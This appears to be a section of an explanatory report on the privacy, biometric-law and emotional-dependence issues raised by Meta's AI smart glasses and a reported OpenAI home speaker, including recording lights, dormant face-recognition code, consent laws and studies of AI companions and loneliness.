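Meta's main protection for bystanders is a white light beside the camera. Meta's *Privacy, built in every pair* describes the light as visible even during the day. The Hamburg authority found it essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight, and useful only to someone standing close and looking directly at the frame. On second-generation glasses, the light doesn't turn on when the wearer asks the assistant about the surroundings.

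People can miss a recording light even when it is visible. In a 2015 experiment by Portnoff and colleagues, only 45% of people working on a laptop noticed that its webcam light was on, and only 5% noticed when working on paper in front of the laptop. A stranger on a train has even less reason to look for a light on someone's glasses. There seems to be no comparable large test for glasses, a gap that some authorities have criticized, according to the G7 compendium.

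Some wearers also hide the light deliberately. In August 2026, CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses* reported on a woman who was secretly filmed and said "I had no say." Meta's software used to check for a covered light only when recording began, so wearers could cover it a moment later. Meta has since fixed this and now also disables the camera if someone has damaged the light. It told CBS News that companies selling this kind of tampering had shut down (*Meta says AI glasses fix stops users from secretly recording others*). TechRadar's *'Not easily visible… particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight'* reports that an independent test confirmed the fix for covered lights.

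In Germany, the campaign group HateAid (2026) filed a criminal complaint in August against managers at Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and several retailers. The complaint relies on a law against recording devices disguised as everyday objects. Germany's network regulator used an earlier version of that law in 2017 to ban My Friend Cayla, an internet-connected talking doll. The law applies less obviously to a device that is recognizable as a speaker, but it might cover a lamp with a hidden microphone.

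### Face recognition

Face recognition turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with stored lists. Buchodi (2026), in *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, found software for this in the phone app for Meta's glasses. Given a test photo, it worked as follows:

1. One model found the face in the picture.
2. Another turned the face into 2,048 numbers, which we can call *a*.
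3. The app compared *a* with each stored face *b* by their cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|), which is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction.
4. When a stored face was similar enough, the phone displayed "Person Recognized".

Even an accurate face-recognition system would make mistakes in a crowd. Suppose it wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons, the wearer has stored 200 faces, and 500 strangers walk past in a day. The glasses would make 500 × 200 = 100,000 comparisons and give about one stranger the wrong name each day.

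Buchodi ran the software by calling it directly and found no sign that it was active for ordinary users. WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*, published on 4 June, reported that Meta called the feature NameTag internally and had shipped the code while saying publicly that it was still "thinking through" the idea. In April, more than 70 advocacy groups had asked Meta to drop NameTag because stalkers could use it, according to EPIC's *WIRED* (2026).

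An update on 5 June removed nearly all of the code, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Meta denied that the timing was related to WIRED's article and said it had made no decision about the feature (The Next Web, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). Later that month, Meta said the feature was not in active development (MacRumors, *Meta Launches Its Own $299 Smart Glasses Ahead of Apple's Debut*, 2026). A Meta patent published in August describes recognizing the people at an event and making a highlight video (Cox, *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People*, 2026). Companies patent many things they never sell, so the shipped code is much better evidence of Meta's interest.

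Sunglass Hut's guidance for answering customers' questions says the glasses have no face recognition. This could have been literally true even when the face recognition code existed, since the code was in the phone app. The guidance also suggests steering worried customers toward the recording light.

OpenAI's speaker would reportedly use facial recognition to check who is making a purchase (ChannelNews' *OpenAI Tipped To Launch AI Smart Speaker With Camera*). Comparing a face with those of three or four family members makes false matches much less likely than searching a large database. But the speaker may have to measure a guest's face to determine that the guest is not the account holder.

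In Illinois, a company generally needs written consent before it collects someone's face data, and people can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Texas also requires consent, but only its attorney general can sue. Facebook paid $650 million to settle an Illinois case over photo tagging, and Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion. Under Meta AI's terms, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Meta won’t answer whether it’s smart glasses are using the images*, users agree not to upload images of anyone they know lives in either state unless they have the legal authority to consent for that person. Most people who wear the glasses have presumably never read this, and they can't tell where a stranger lives.

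Keeping the data on the device may help OpenAI. An Illinois appeals court ruled in 2022 that Apple did not possess or collect Face ID data, because the data stayed on customers' phones and under their control. Google says face matching on its Nest Hub Max display sends no images to the company. OpenAI could instead leave the feature out in some places, as Amazon did in Illinois and Texas when it introduced face recognition on Ring doorbells.

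In the EU, a company generally needs explicit consent to identify people by their faces. The Hamburg authority thinks both Meta and the wearer would have to meet that standard if Meta turned on face recognition.

### The case over children's Alexa recordings

US law requires online services to get a parent's permission before collecting personal data from children under 13. In 2023 the US government accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failing to delete all of the data when parents asked. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. Gizmodo conflates this case with another about employees' access to video from Ring cameras. Amazon settled that case separately for $5.8 million.

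The fine was tiny for Amazon, but the settlement also required the company to delete some of the data and barred it from using that data to improve its products. For a model developer, those restrictions could hurt more than the fine. In 2025, US regulators tightened the rules by adding voiceprints and face templates to the children's data they protect. A family speaker that recognizes faces would have to comply from its first day on sale.

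### A "humanlike" companion

The description "humanlike" comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. In October 2025, the Financial Times quoted someone familiar with the project who wanted "a friend who's a computer who isn't your weird AI girlfriend". The same month, Ive said he wanted the devices to make people happier and less disconnected. A warm assistant that people use briefly and then put away could fit these aims, but someone who lives alone could easily come to rely emotionally on a speaker with moving parts that starts conversations.

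OpenAI helped run the most relevant experiment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, but this advantage shrank with heavy use. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less with other people.

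The study randomly assigned participants to voice or text, so differences between those groups are good evidence of a causal effect. But participants chose how long to talk, so the finding about heavy use may partly reflect the kind of people who talk more. The study also tested a chatbot on a screen, and a physical device in the kitchen might have a stronger effect.

Other experiments found short-term benefits. De Freitas and colleagues reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The effect continued over a week of daily use, which is too short to tell whether people eventually see their friends less.

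If a survey finds that people who use AI companions are lonelier than people who don't, that doesn't tell us whether the companions made them lonely. Lonely people may be more likely to try one. Suppose that 20% of young people are lonely, a third of all young people use an AI companion, lonely young people are twice as likely as others to use one, and the companion has no effect on loneliness. About 33% of users would then be lonely, compared with 13% of non-users. Something else, such as moving to a new city or being too anxious to meet people, could also cause both loneliness and companion use. To investigate whether companions cause loneliness, researchers would need to follow the same people over time, or randomly offer the companion to some of them.

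OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With nearly a billion weekly users, that would be about 1.5 million people. OpenAI both defined and measured the problem itself. The company said it had trained its model to encourage connections with other people.

A device's dependence on servers is also more serious when users are attached to it. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, some users complained that they had lost a friend, and the company quickly restored the model for paying customers. In December 2024 the startup Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 robot for children, would probably stop working. Parents had to explain to their children why the robot could no longer talk. Embodied later released software to help owners keep their robots running.

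A California law on companion chatbots may apply to a device like OpenAI's. Since January 2026, it has required operators to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. The law exempts speakers that act as voice assistants, but only if they neither sustain a relationship across conversations nor tend to provoke emotional responses. A "humanlike" speaker that remembers its owner would probably not qualify for the exemption.

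### Disabled and older users

ElliQ, a companion device for older adults, is the closest existing product to the speaker in Bloomberg's reports. New York State's Office for the Aging gave it to hundreds of older people and reported in 2023 that loneliness had fallen by 95%. That effect is implausibly large, the program had no control group, and users who disliked the device may have stopped answering questions about it. But people who would otherwise spend most days without a conversation are likely to benefit somewhat, and a voice-controlled speaker is easier to use than a phone for someone with shaky hands.

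For disabled people, the camera and microphones can be the reason to buy the device. *Smart glasses*, guidance from Luxembourg's privacy regulator, the CNPD, lists greater independence for people with impaired sight or hearing among the benefits. In July 2026 Meta donated 15,000 pairs of smart glasses to visually impaired adults in Ireland, PPC Land reports. The Hamburg authority accepts that a blind wearer's need for help may sometimes outweigh a bystander's objection, partly because a cane or guide dog helps other people understand why the wearer has the glasses.

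Blind users also give up more of their own privacy, because each question about a letter or medicine bottle can send Meta a picture that a contractor may review. Engadget advises against using the AI features on documents with personal details, but reading such documents is one of the main things blind owners need the glasses for.
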